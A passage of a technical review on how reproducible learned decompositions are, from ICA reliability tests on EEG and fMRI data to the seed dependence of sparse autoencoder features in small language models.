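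Some failures were less clear. One strong component looked like a single source on the midline of the head, but neither half of the recording contained it. One half had a component resembling part of its scalp pattern, and the other had one resembling the rest. Another component failed because its counterparts in the two halves had a scalp-pattern distance of 0.29, just over the limit of 0.28. Groppe and colleagues suspect that such borderline components are real but need more data than half a recording provides.

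To see how much halving the data weakened the check, Groppe and colleagues also ran ICA on 1,000 bootstrapped data sets per participant. For this comparison, they accepted a component if its median distances from its counterparts were below the limits, which is a looser criterion than requiring three pairs to agree. An average of 44 components per participant were reliable with the halves and 45 with the bootstraps, a difference that was not statistically significant. The distances from the two methods were also highly correlated. Three ICA runs thus gave much the same result as 1,001, although they expect the bootstrap to do better on smaller or noisier recordings.

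The number of reliable components fell as the amount of data decreased, in two experiments with 64 channels and two with about 30. This is evidence that the threshold does not pass poor components regardless of the data. The percentage of reliable components rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of time points per squared channel, so each doubling of the data added about the same number of percentage points. Under an earlier rule of thumb, a recording needs at least 20 time points per squared channel. For 64 channels, that is 81,920 time points, or about five and a half minutes at 250 measurements per second. With that much data, only a moderate share of the components were reliable.

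A change in preprocessing also had a large effect. EEG researchers commonly subtract from each trial the average voltage during the 100 milliseconds before the stimulus. After this step, one participant had only 9 reliable components out of 30, despite a long recording. When Groppe and colleagues subtracted the average of the whole trial instead, the participant had 25. The same change increased the number of reliable components in all 48 data sets from the four experiments, by over 26% on average. Groppe and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest two possible reasons. Subtracting the whole-trial average weakens slow fluctuations, which may be hard for ICA to separate, and a baseline from such a short window may add noise.

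Later researchers adapted split-half checks to other decisions. *Rhythmic Components in Extracranial Brain Signals Reveal Multifaceted Task Modulation* (2016) uses odd and even trials to choose how many components to extract, adding components until the two halves start to differ. A component has to score above 0.5 on each of the following: the rhythm's strength and timing across the sensors, and its frequencies. *Measuring auditory cortical responses in Tursiops truncatus* (2021), a study of dolphins, applies the Groppe method and recommends, as a control, checking that components from two sets of brain responses to sound resemble each other more than they resemble components from heartbeat recordings.

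### Sine and cosine

More data cannot make every component repeatable. Suppose two sources are sin t and cos t, and an algorithm mixes them by rotating through an angle θ:

cos θ · sin t + sin θ · cos t = sin(t + θ)

cos θ · cos t − sin θ · sin t = cos(t + θ)

The result is another sine and cosine, shifted in time. Plotting the sine against the cosine gives the same circle for both the old pair and the new one, so an algorithm that looks for non-Gaussian signals cannot distinguish between them. Because θ can be any angle, infinitely many decompositions are equally good. ICA cannot separate two Gaussian sources for the same reason, since their cloud of points is also round.

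Harmeling, Meinecke and Müller, in *Analysing ICA Components by Injecting Noise* (2003), tested this case with a mixture of seven signals: speech, music, a sine, a cosine, uniform noise and two Gaussian noises. They extracted the components, added a little noise, remixed them, reran ICA and measured how far each component rotated. With an algorithm that relies on non-Gaussianity, speech, music and the uniform noise were stable. The sine and cosine were unstable individually but together formed a stable two-dimensional group, as did the two Gaussian noises.

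An earlier method, from Meinecke, Ziehe and colleagues' *Estimating the Reliability of ICA Projections* (2001), finds such groups by running ICA on bootstrapped data and measuring how much each pair of components rotates within its own plane. A sine and a cosine rotate freely into each other but hardly at all into speech or music. A component's uncertainty is its largest rotation variance with any partner, and that partner is the component it gets mixed up with.

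The split-half test has no such step and would probably reject both the sine and the cosine, even though the plane they span is reproducible. Groppe and colleagues accept this limitation because EEG researchers are usually interested in single components.

### Scoring prediction as well as reproducibility

Groppe and colleagues suggest using their test to choose algorithms and preprocessing, but they call reliability a necessary, not sufficient, condition for a good result. Artifacts can also be reliable, as in the Icasso test. Meinecke and colleagues found three reliable components in an MEG recording. One followed the music the participant heard, but the other two were a slow drift and a measurement artifact.

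NPAIRS, short for "nonparametric prediction, activation, influence, and reproducibility resampling", adds a check on whether the result has anything to do with the experiment. Strother and colleagues introduced it in *The Quantitative Evaluation of Functional Neuroimaging Experiments* (2002), where they applied it to 12 sets of brain scans from people performing movement tasks. It scores a whole analysis, including the preprocessing, as follows:

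1. Split the participants, or one person's scans, into two halves.
2. On each half, train a model to tell from a scan what the person was doing, such as a task or rest. The model also produces a map of the brain areas it relies on.
3. Compute prediction, P, as the average probability that each model assigns to the correct condition for scans from the other half.
4. Compute reproducibility, R, as the correlation between the two maps.
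5. Repeat with other random splits where possible, and average the scores or take their medians.

A perfect analysis has P = 1 and R = 1. To choose between analyses, researchers can pick the one with the smallest distance from that point:

D = √((1 − P)² + (1 − R)²)

If the model produces several maps, their order and signs are arbitrary. In *The NPAIRS Computational Statistics Framework for Data Analysis in Neuroimaging*, Strother, Oder and colleagues (2010) solve this by matching the results from each half to a model trained on all the data, much as Groppe and colleagues use the full recording. They also convert R into a signal-to-noise ratio, √(2R/(1 − R)), so an R of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1.4 and an R of 0.8 gives 2.8.

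A bad analysis can score well on either reproducibility or prediction alone. *An Automated, Adaptive Framework for Optimizing Preprocessing Pipelines in Task-Based Functional MRI* (Churchill, Spring and colleagues, 2015) gives an extreme example of each. An analysis that always outputs the same map, whatever the data, is perfectly reproducible but predicts nothing. A model that uses only a few points in the brain may predict almost perfectly but use different points in each half of the data, because many points would work equally well.

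Real data show a milder version of this conflict. In *Optimizing the fMRI data-processing pipeline using prediction and reproducibility performance metrics*, Strother, La Conte and colleagues (2004) scanned 16 people who pressed a sensor between thumb and forefinger at five levels of force. They varied the number of principal components given to the model. For the strongest map, reproducibility was best with about 50 components and prediction with about 200. A weaker map, which showed how brain activity changed with force, lacked the primary motor cortex response at its most reproducible setting, but showed it clearly at the setting with the best prediction.

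Conroy, Walz and Sajda (2013), in *Fast Bootstrapping and Permutation Testing for Assessing Reproducibility and Interpretability*, trained models to tell rare sounds from common ones using scans of 14 people. When they chose the models' settings for accuracy alone, the whole-brain maps were significantly reproducible for only 7 people. Choosing settings for both accuracy and reproducibility raised this to all 14, with little loss of accuracy. But their training sets overlapped heavily, so this was an easier test of reproducibility than separate halves would be.

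Some artifacts can score well on both measures. In the force experiment, the model also had to tell six rest periods apart by their order in time. Slow drifts in the scanner signal helped it do so, which raised the prediction score, and the drift maps were as reproducible as the map of the response to force. Strother and colleagues removed slow trends until the model could no longer tell the rest periods apart. Head movements that coincide with a task cause a similar problem, since they repeat in both halves and can help a model identify the task. Churchill and colleagues therefore used a separate procedure to reject analyses with such movement artifacts before comparing scores.

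## Significance tests for components across people and sessions

The split-half test has an unknown false-positive rate, and both halves come from one person in one session. *Testing the ICA mixing matrix based on inter-subject or inter-session consistency* (Hyvärinen, 2011) addressed both limits by running ICA separately on data from several people, or from several sessions with one person, and calculating how often chance alone would produce matches between components as close as those observed. *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency* (Hyvärinen and Ramkumar, 2013) extended the method to the spatial maps of fMRI.

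The two versions compare different parts of the ICA result. For EEG and MEG, the 2011 test compares the patterns across the sensors (the columns of A), because two people at rest are not expected to show the same activity at the same moment. For fMRI, the 2013 test compares the spatial maps.

### The null hypothesis

Most ICA algorithms work in two stages. The first, called whitening, rescales the data so that the signals are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The second stage then only has to find the right rotation. The null hypothesis is that the second stage returned a random rotation for each person, with every rotation equally likely, and that different people's underlying patterns are unrelated.

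The null hypothesis covers two possibilities, that the algorithm failed completely or that the brains have nothing in common. The 2011 version represents both with a single random rotation. That does not work for spatial maps, because rotating a person's true maps would blend them, and they would no longer be independent as ICA assumes. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar therefore use the rotation only to represent the algorithm's failure. For differences between brains, they assume that each true map is a separate random draw from some distribution of maps. They estimate the effect of this distribution from the data without specifying the distribution itself.

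### The similarity of two random directions

Under the null hypothesis of the 2011 test, two people's components are random directions in a space of n dimensions. To find the distribution of their cosine similarity, *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) treats one vector as the first axis of the space, so that the cosine is simply the first coordinate of the other vector. One can generate a random direction, as *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) does, by taking n independent Gaussian numbers g₁, …, gₙ and dividing them by the length of the resulting vector. The squared cosine is therefore

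cos² = g₁² / (g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²)

The squared cosine is the share that one squared Gaussian number contributes to a sum of n of them, so it follows a Beta(1/2, (n − 1)/2) distribution. The first parameter is half the number of squared terms in the numerator (one), and the second is half the number of remaining terms (n − 1). The n shares add up to 1, so the average squared cosine is 1/n. In 100 dimensions, a chance cosine is typically about 0.1 in size.

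The 2011 test applies this result to a weighted cosine, which amounts to comparing the patterns after whitening. The test assumes that one whitening matrix suits every person, as Hyvärinen and Ramkumar state in *Testing in unsupervised learning (ICA, really), with applications to brain imaging*, a talk about both tests.

### Effective dimension

Brain maps are smooth, like the scalp patterns that defeated the permutation test, so two unrelated maps with 10,000 voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan) resemble each other more than two random directions in 10,000 dimensions would. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar keep the Beta distribution but replace n with an effective dimension:

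ñ = 1 / (average squared similarity between components of different people)

For random directions, the average squared similarity is 1/n, so the formula gives ñ = n. Smoothness raises the average and lowers ñ. For example, an average of 0.005 gives an ñ of 200, regardless of how many voxels the maps have.

The average squared similarity under the null hypothesis can be computed from the observed similarities, without randomly rotating everyone's components thousands of times, because a rotation only redistributes the squared similarities among the pairs and leaves their total unchanged. Genuine matches also raise this average, which makes the test somewhat stricter. In their fMRI data, Hyvärinen and Ramkumar found effective dimensions between 100 and 500, depending mainly on how many principal components they kept.

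### Two error rates

With 12 people and 40 components each, there are 105,600 pairs of components from different people, and some will look similar by chance. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), which compares text embeddings, uses a cut-off of three standard deviations. About 0.27% of random pairs exceed it, so it would produce about 285 false matches here.

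For each component, Hyvärinen and Ramkumar keep only the best match in each of the other people. The best of 40 candidates is bound to be more similar than a typical one, so they compute the match's p-value from the distribution of the largest of 40 independent similarities. This accounts for the selection effect that left the split-half test without a known error rate.

A cluster starts with two matching components from different people. Because announcing a cluster that does not exist is the more serious mistake, Hyvärinen and Ramkumar limit the probability of making it even once. They use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For n components and r people, their formula gives

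m = n × r(r − 1)/2 = 40 × 66 = 2,640

At an error rate of 5%, the first pair therefore needs a p-value below 0.05/2,640, or about 0.000019.

A wrong member in a real cluster does less harm, so when adding members, Hyvärinen and Ramkumar limit only the proportion of false members. Standard procedures would instead limit the proportion of false links between components. If one false link adds a wrong member to a cluster of ten true members, which already has 45 links, then 1 of 46 links is false but 1 of 11 members is. With r people in total, a cluster of c members has c(r − c) possible links to the remaining people. If each link has a probability α of being a false positive, the expected number of false additions is at most (r − c)α per true member. Since c is at least 2, dividing the permitted rate by r − 2 is enough to control the proportion of false members. With 12 people and a permitted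 rate of 0.05, a new member needs a p-value below 0.05/10 = 0.005.

For 12 people, 40 components and error rates of 5%, these formulas imply the following minimum similarities:

| Effective dimension | To start a cluster | To join a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 500 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

If the test treated 10,000 voxels as independent, as in the last row, almost any two smooth maps could match. Even with a realistic effective dimension, a significant match can be weak. At a similarity of 0.29, each map accounts for only about 8% of the variance in the other. A low p-value means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the match, but readers still need the similarity to judge whether two components are nearly the same.

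### Single, complete and median linkage

A cluster can contain at most one component per person. The rules for adding a component differ in how many of its links to existing members have to be significant:

- **Single linkage** requires one significant link.
- **Complete linkage** requires every link to be significant.
- **Median linkage** requires more than half of them to be significant.

Single linkage can form chains. If component A resembles B and B resembles C, all three join the same cluster even when A and C have little in common. Complete linkage prevents this, but a single weak similarity can exclude a component that belongs in the cluster. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar propose median linkage as a compromise but report no results for it.

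The choice made a visible difference on real scans. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar used ten-minute resting fMRI recordings of 10 healthy people and extracted the same number of components from each person.

| Components per person | Error rates | Linkage | Clusters | Average members | Components in a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 5% | Single | 25 | 6.92 | 36.1% |
| 48 | 5% | Complete | 36 | 4.14 | 31.0% |
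| 48 | 1% | Complete | 34 | 3.88 | 27.5% |
| 75 | 5% | Complete | 93 | 3.92 | 48.7% |
| 25 | 5% | Complete | 18 | 4.22 | 30.4% |

Single linkage gave fewer and larger clusters, some of them quite mixed, so Hyvärinen and Ramkumar tentatively prefer complete linkage for these data. Reducing the allowed error rates to a fifth removed only two clusters. Changing the number of components had a much larger effect, giving 18 clusters at one setting and 93 at another.

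Three hand-picked clusters resembled known networks: a motor network, an auditory area and part of the default-mode network, which is active when people rest. Each contained components from only five or six of the ten people. The default-mode network was split over several clusters, which is common with this many components. Earlier work had found it in one piece with 10 components and in up to four pieces with 50.

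Most components joined no cluster. Some of these may reflect real differences between people, whose ages ranged from 37 to 64. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar also suspect the randomness of ICA, since each run may find only some of the possible components, and two people's runs may find different ones. Their software, Hyvärinen's *ISCTEST*, is incompatible with results from the Icasso package, according to the software's page, so users can't use Icasso to address this by repeating ICA for each person. This is probably because the test assumes orthogonal components, and Icasso's may not be orthogonal since they can come from different runs.

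### Simulated people

Hyvärinen and Ramkumar checked the error rates on artificial data for 12 people with 40 components each. The shared maps were small blobs on a 25 × 25 grid, with added noise. In the basic setting, half the people had 20 components in common, and all other components were unrelated. Over 250 trials with both error rates set to 10%, the proportion of false members always stayed clearly below the limit. But the probability of at least one false cluster reached 10% in many cases, and 15% when the noise had frequent extreme values.

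The 2011 test, applied to the same maps, sometimes exceeded the limit for false clusters and found fewer true ones. An updated version, used for the test's original purpose of comparing columns of A, kept both error rates below a 5% target in every scenario.

In the simulation of maps, though, the people without shared components had maps of pure noise. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar left out unrelated blobs because some would have overlapped by chance, making it unclear which maps counted as shared. Real brain maps contain such blobs, so the false-positive rate on real data could be higher.

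### What separate data sets add

Hyvärinen's review *Independent component analysis: recent advances* (2013) recommends using separate data sets to obtain a p-value, which neither repeated runs on one recording nor bootstrapping readily gives. A quirk of one recording can return in every rerun, but there is no reason to expect it in another person's data.

A component that occurs in only one person will fail the test even if it is real. A researcher can test such a component by comparing several sessions from that person or by splitting one recording into parts.

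The method can also handle far more components than Icasso. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar stored only the strongest links, which let them test the columns of A for 256 simulated people with 256 components each (65,536 in total) on a computer with 2.4 gigabytes of memory. Spatial maps take up more memory, so the same computer could handle only 64 people with 64 components each.

In their talk, Hyvärinen and Ramkumar suggest using the test for other kinds of unsupervised learning if the features lie in a bounded set such as the unit sphere. An SAE's unit-length decoder vectors meet this condition. The test would still need changes, because an SAE has more features than dimensions, so the features cannot all be orthogonal.

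### Consistent results from a wrong model

Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the data sets share some structure that ICA picks up. That structure may be an artifact, and Hyvärinen and Ramkumar note that their test does not favour brain activity over artifacts. It may also be a distorted version of the real sources, if an unsuitable model distorts everyone's data in the same way.

Adali, Kantar and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Matrix and Tensor Decompositions*, examine this second problem. They ask first whether a decomposition is unique. For any invertible matrix Z,

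X = AS = (AZ)(Z⁻¹S)

so the data X alone cannot determine A and S. Extra assumptions, such as independence or sparsity, have to single out one answer, and without that guarantee Adali and colleagues see little sense in giving the components a physical meaning. What counts as unique also depends on the algorithm. One that uses each signal's correlation with its own past can separate even Gaussian sources, if they differ in that respect.

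Their other requirement is model match, meaning that the model's assumptions fit how the data arose. They compared two ICA algorithms, Infomax and EBM, on mixtures of five artificial sources, with 100 random starts each. Infomax, in the version they used, assumes sources with heavier tails than a Gaussian, while EBM adapts to the sources it finds. Both worked well on heavy-tailed sources, and Infomax's solutions varied less from run to run. Infomax failed to separate light-tailed sources, but EBM succeeded. Infomax's greater consistency, which also made it the winner in Wei and colleagues' comparison on fMRI, therefore does not guarantee accuracy.

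Consistency across runs can still be a useful sign when the model is suitable. Adali and colleagues ran EBM 100 times on scans of 176 people, half of them with schizophrenia, and compared the most and least consistent runs. The ratio of slow to fast fluctuations, which tends to be higher for brain activity than for noise from breathing or the heartbeat, averaged 6.89 across 28 components in the most consistent run and 5.55 in the least consistent one. The difference is modest compared with the standard deviations among components, which were about 3, and it comes from only two runs.

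Because a consistent result can come from a biased model, Adali and colleagues advise choosing a run by both its consistency and the value of its cost function, which the algorithm minimises. The run with the lowest cost can also be wrong. In another experiment, they decomposed light measurements from mixtures of three amino acids, with added noise, using 1,000 random starts. With three components, nearly every start led to the correct spectra. With four or five components, the run with the lowest cost fitted the noise and did not recover the correct spectra.

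## Nine dictionaries from one small language model

Early comparisons gave SAE researchers little reason to adopt such tests. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on the small language model GPT-2 and found that 94% of features had a close counterpart in another dictionary of the same size. Their paper had circulated as an anonymous conference submission in 2024. That year, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* also reported that ordinary ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 learned similar features from different seeds, though it gave no percentage. But it found that SAEs trained to preserve the network's output, instead of reconstructing its activations, learned quite different features from each seed.

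In January 2025, Paulo and Belrose reported a much lower figure. They trained two TopK SAEs that differed only in their starting weights and found that the two shared 42% of their features. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

### Changing only the starting weights

Paulo and Belrose studied Pythia-160M, an openly available language model with 160 million parameters. They trained their SAEs on the output of its sixth multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that processes each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. This output has 768 dimensions, and each SAE's dictionary had 32,768 features, or about 43 per dimension. They used 8 billion tokens for training, taken from the Pile, the text collection that Pythia was trained on.

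Every SAE saw the same data in the same order, which may make the runs more alike than fully independent ones. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) also used a fixed order in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* and suspect that it makes features easier to match. If each run used a new data order, the shared fraction might fall below 42%.

### The shared-feature rule

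An SAE's decoder starts as a copy of its encoder, but the two can diverge during training. Paulo and Belrose therefore run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They call a feature shared if both matchings give it the same partner and the cosine similarity is at least 0.7 in both. All other features are unpaired.

The requirement that both vectors agree is similar to the split-half test, which checks both activity and scalp pattern. Later studies have adopted this rule. For example, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the shared fraction alongside two looser measures.

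Two vectors with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, which is not especially close. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, had used the same cut-off to compare small and large dictionaries and called the choice somewhat arbitrary. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, gave a better reason for it in an earlier blog post. The similarities form two clusters, one high and one low, and a cut-off of 0.7 excludes over 99% of the features whose two matchings disagree.

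Similarities this high are unlikely to arise by chance. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given feature would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with it. Real features are not spread evenly over all directions, so the true chance level is probably higher, but 0.7 leaves a wide margin.

Lim and colleagues checked whether features matched at this threshold also respond to the same text. They used a smaller model, Pythia-70M, and matched only the decoder vectors. The activations of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for a feature and its second-best match. The threshold seems to identify real counterparts, at least in that model.

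It may still reject some. Where the two matchings agreed, the average similarity was 0.72, barely above the threshold, so a small change in the threshold could noticeably change the shared fraction. The blog post describes the same model, layer, dictionary size, amount of data and rule, but gives a shared fraction of 53% instead of 42%. The paper does not explain the difference, which could come from a setting such as k, the number of active features.

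### From two runs to nine

A feature left unpaired in a comparison of two runs could be a one-off or one that many other runs would find. To tell these apart, Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs from new seeds and matched features across all 36 pairs. For every group of two to nine SAEs, they took each SAE in turn as the base and counted its features that had no counterpart in any other SAE in the group. They then averaged the counts for each group size.

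About 35% of the features appeared in only one of the nine SAEs. In their preprint, Paulo and Belrose write that close to 60% of features could depend on the seed, which is the share that had no match between two runs. The two figures are compatible because a feature that recurs in half of all runs still depends on the seed.

The decline from 58% to 35% is surprisingly small. If every feature had the same 42% chance of a counterpart in each new run, only about 1% of features (0.58⁸) would have no counterpart in any of the eight other runs. Features must therefore differ greatly in how often they recur.

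Paulo and Belrose fitted the curve with a power law plus an offset. If m is the number of SAEs, the share of features found in only one is

u(m) = a·m⁻ᵇ + c

The first term shrinks towards zero as m grows, which leaves the offset c. This formula fitted significantly better than a power law without the offset. If it held for any number of runs, a fixed share of every dictionary would never recur.

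Nine runs are too few to establish this. Let pᵢ be the reappearance probability of feature i, the chance that a newly trained dictionary contains a close counterpart. The expected share found in only one of m runs is then the average of (1 − pᵢ)ᵐ⁻¹ over all features. In the long run, only features with a probability of exactly zero remain. The following two (invented) populations give almost identical results for two and nine runs:

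| | 2 runs | 9 runs | 101 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **35% of features never recur; the rest have a 65% chance** | 58% | 35% | 35% |
| **38% of features have a 1% chance; the rest have a 67% chance** | 58% | 35% | 14% |

The curve would have an offset in the first case but not in the second. The fit is also hard to judge because every point on the curve comes from the same nine SAEs, so the points are not independent. The distinction hardly matters to an auditor, though, because a feature with a 1% chance of recurring is almost as hard to confirm as one that never recurs.

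### Dictionary size, k and training length

Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features. In the blog post's comparison, more than 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 had no counterpart, even with the similarity threshold removed so that the two matchings only had to agree on the partner. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found the same trend, with matches for 91.8% of features in dictionaries of 512, 87.0% in dictionaries of 4,096 and 54.5% in dictionaries of 32,768. The largest dictionaries also had twice as many active features per input, which probably explains part of the drop from 87.0% to 54.5%.

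The lowest figure that Paulo and Belrose highlight, 30%, comes from SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, a model about 50 times the size of Pythia-160M. The training text and dictionary size also differed, so the result does not show that larger models have less reproducible features. Few researchers could easily repeat such a comparison with the same method, because matching two dictionaries of 131,000 features took eight hours and over 300 gigabytes of memory, according to the blog post.

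Raising k also reduced the overlap. Lim and colleagues trained three SAEs with 8,192 features at each of three values of k, and called a feature stable if its decoder vector had a match in both other runs. After a billion tokens, 64% of features were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3% at k = 256. At k = 256, 69% of the features were dead, meaning they never fired. A dead feature probably stays close to its random starting direction, so it has little chance of a match. Among the features that did fire, still only about 16% were stable. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions, so 256 active features may be too many for sparsity to constrain the solution much.

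Longer training, by contrast, brought the runs closer together. In the experiments by Lim and colleagues, among features that matched in either both or neither of the other two runs, the share that matched in both rose from 15% at 50 million tokens to 76% at a billion. Some of the disagreement in published comparisons may therefore come from SAEs that needed more training, though Paulo and Belrose still found 58% of features unpaired after 8 billion tokens.

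The choice of layer mattered less. Overlap was nearly constant across Pythia's middle layers and lower in the early and last layers. In GPT-2 and another small model, SmolLM, overlap was higher for SAEs on MLP outputs than for SAEs on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Pythia did not show this pattern.

### Why earlier studies found more agreement

The SAE type explains at least part of the gap between 94% and 42%. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity. Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, also overlapped more than TopK SAEs when trained with the same sparsity penalty as ReLU SAEs. But Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs were more consistent, so this ranking may not hold in other settings.

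Paulo and Belrose also point out that the earlier SAEs had fewer features, but this is a weaker explanation. The SAEs in the end-to-end study started with 46,080 features, about 26,000 of which stayed active in the main example. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features.

The studies also counted differently, as the table shows.

| Study | SAEs | What counts as a match | Features matched |
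|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | ReLU, GPT-2 residual stream | Nearest decoder vector above 0.7 | 94% |
| Lim and colleagues | TopK, Pythia-160M residual stream | Nearest decoder vector at least 0.7 in both other runs | 67% |
| Paulo and Belrose | TopK, Pythia-160M MLP | Same partner and at least 0.7 for encoder and decoder | 42% |

Leask and colleagues ignored the encoder and allowed several features to match the same partner. Allowing repeated matches probably had little effect, since Paulo and Belrose got nearly the same shared fraction with nearest-neighbour matching. Ignoring the encoder can only raise the shared fraction, but nobody has reported by how much for these SAEs.

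### How often a feature fires

Firing frequency seems to be only a rough guide to which features in a single dictionary are reproducible. Paulo and Belrose counted how often each feature of one SAE fired over 10 million tokens. The most active features tended to have counterparts in all eight other SAEs, and the least active in none. Between these extremes, many unpaired features fired more often than the average feature with eight counterparts, and firing frequency seemed to fall as similarity rose.

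The blog post attributed the frequent but unpaired features to splitting and absorption. In absorption, a general feature such as "starts with L" does not activate on the word "lion" because a specific feature for "lion" covers it. Different runs could absorb different words and so learn different versions of the general feature. In the paper, Paulo and Belrose no longer favour this as the main cause. Absorption increases with longer training, but so does the overlap between seeds. They also found no absorption in their MLP SAEs, although the available test was designed mainly for the residual stream.

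Lim and colleagues measured how well frequency predicts stability. Given one stable and one unstable feature, frequency alone ranked the stable one higher 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Crowding, a feature's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary, was a better predictor and was right 82% of the time. Features in crowded regions were more likely to recur. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in where to place each feature. Combining six such statistics raised the figure to 87%, but fitting the predictor still requires training several SAEs once.

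### Interpretable features that other runs miss

Unpaired features would matter little if they were all noise, so Paulo and Belrose tested whether they were. They had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read 40 examples of text that activated a feature and write a short explanation. The model then used the explanation to try to distinguish 100 passages that activated the feature from 100 that did not. The feature's detection score is the proportion of passages the model classified correctly. The average score was 0.72, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

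Features that recurred in more runs had higher scores on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well. One feature, which scored 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The Hungarian algorithm, which has to give every feature a partner even when no close match is left, paired it with a feature for characters inside longer words, often in a foreign language. That feature scored 0.56, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. By contrast, two features with a similarity of 0.75 both responded to percent signs and scored 0.95 and 0.97.

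Paulo and Belrose chose the first pair because one explanation scored well and the other poorly, so the pair shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. It also doesn't show that the second SAE lost the information about country names. Several of that SAE's features could represent country names jointly, and one-to-one matching would not detect this.

### When every run starts from the same seed

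A shared seed can make dictionaries look more reproducible than they are. Paulo and Belrose point out that the common seed of the Gemma Scope SAEs probably helped *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) match features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. If two SAEs of the same size start with identical weights, feature 17 initially points in the same direction in both. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so training may move the two features in similar ways and keep them close together. With separate seeds, the two SAEs would have to learn the same direction independently.

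In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) demonstrated the effect in archetypal SAEs, whose decoder vectors are weighted averages of representative data points. Earlier experiments had found these SAEs unusually stable, but every run had started from the same decoder vectors. When Brzozowski and Chung repeated this shared start on Pythia-160M, the distance between the two dictionaries was zero before training and remained zero. They then gave each run its own random start. After 50 million tokens, the average similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour in the other run was about 0.65, compared with 0.83 for ordinary TopK SAEs.

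They recommend plotting the distance between runs throughout training, because if runs start close together, their closeness at the end is not evidence that training brought them together. For dictionaries that someone else has trained, a quick check is to count the matched pairs with the same feature number, which were the clue in the examples from Ghosh and colleagues. A one-to-one matching between two independent runs should produce only about one such pair, whatever the dictionary size.

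### How far the conclusion holds

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete and universal list of the features the model uses. Their data support the claim that a single dictionary is incomplete, because if an interpretable feature appears in one dictionary but not in the other eight, those eight are each missing at least one feature.

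The data do not rule out a true list of features, because runs can disagree even when one exists. Training may get stuck at different local minima, or the dictionary may have room for too many features, as in the synthetic data of Song and colleagues. Paulo and Belrose also did not change any features to see how the model's output responded, so their results do not show whether the model uses the shared features, the unpaired ones or both.

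Leask and colleagues give more direct evidence that the same activations can be divided up in several valid ways. They trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a large dictionary and found that it broke many features into simpler ones. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein separated into parts for science, famous people and Germany, among others. Either version could be right, depending on the purpose. Paulo and Belrose similarly view features as categories that one can keep subdividing, but they did not test how useful their dictionaries were for any task beyond explaining the features.

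They also write that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow. The shared fraction does fall, but the number of shared features can still rise. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, the matched fraction fell from 92% to 55% between the smallest and largest dictionaries, while the number of matched features rose from 470 to 17,856. A larger dictionary can therefore contain many more reproducible features, even though a feature picked from it at random is less likely to be reproducible.

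## A consistency score tested on known features

Song and colleagues are more optimistic than Paulo and Belrose. They argue that SAEs can learn much the same features from every seed if researchers choose a suitable type and settings, and that papers on SAE methods should report consistency alongside reconstruction error and sparsity. They first argued this in a 2025 preprint, *Position*, which they revised for the language-processing conference ACL in 2026. Their evidence is a uniqueness theorem, tests on artificial data and results from two language models.

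### Computing the score

The Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient (PW-MCC) is the average absolute cosine similarity between the decoder vectors of two runs, under the best one-to-one matching:

PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/n) · max Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

The sum runs over the n matched pairs, and the maximum is over all possible matchings. With more than two runs, Song and colleagues average the score over all pairs of runs.

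Take two (invented) dictionaries, each with three features in a space of two dimensions. Their absolute cosines are:

| | b₁ = (0, −1) | b₂ = (0.8, 0.6) | b₃ = (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁ = (1, 0)** | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| **a₂ = (0, 1)** | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| **a₃ = (0.6, 0.8)** | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.60 |

The best matching is a₁ with b₃, a₂ with b₁, and a₃ with b₂, so the PW-MCC is (1 + 1 + 0.96)/3 ≈ 0.99. Neither the extra length of b₃ nor the reversed direction of b₁ affects the score.

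Despite its name, PW-MCC does not use correlations between activations. Other researchers use "MCC" for a score that does, and that score also depends on how the true signals are correlated. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) gives an example with three true signals, where a model recovers one exactly and mixes the other two. If each mixed signal is one true signal plus half of the other, the formula gives 0.93 when those two true signals are uncorrelated and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.8, although the model mixes them in the same way.

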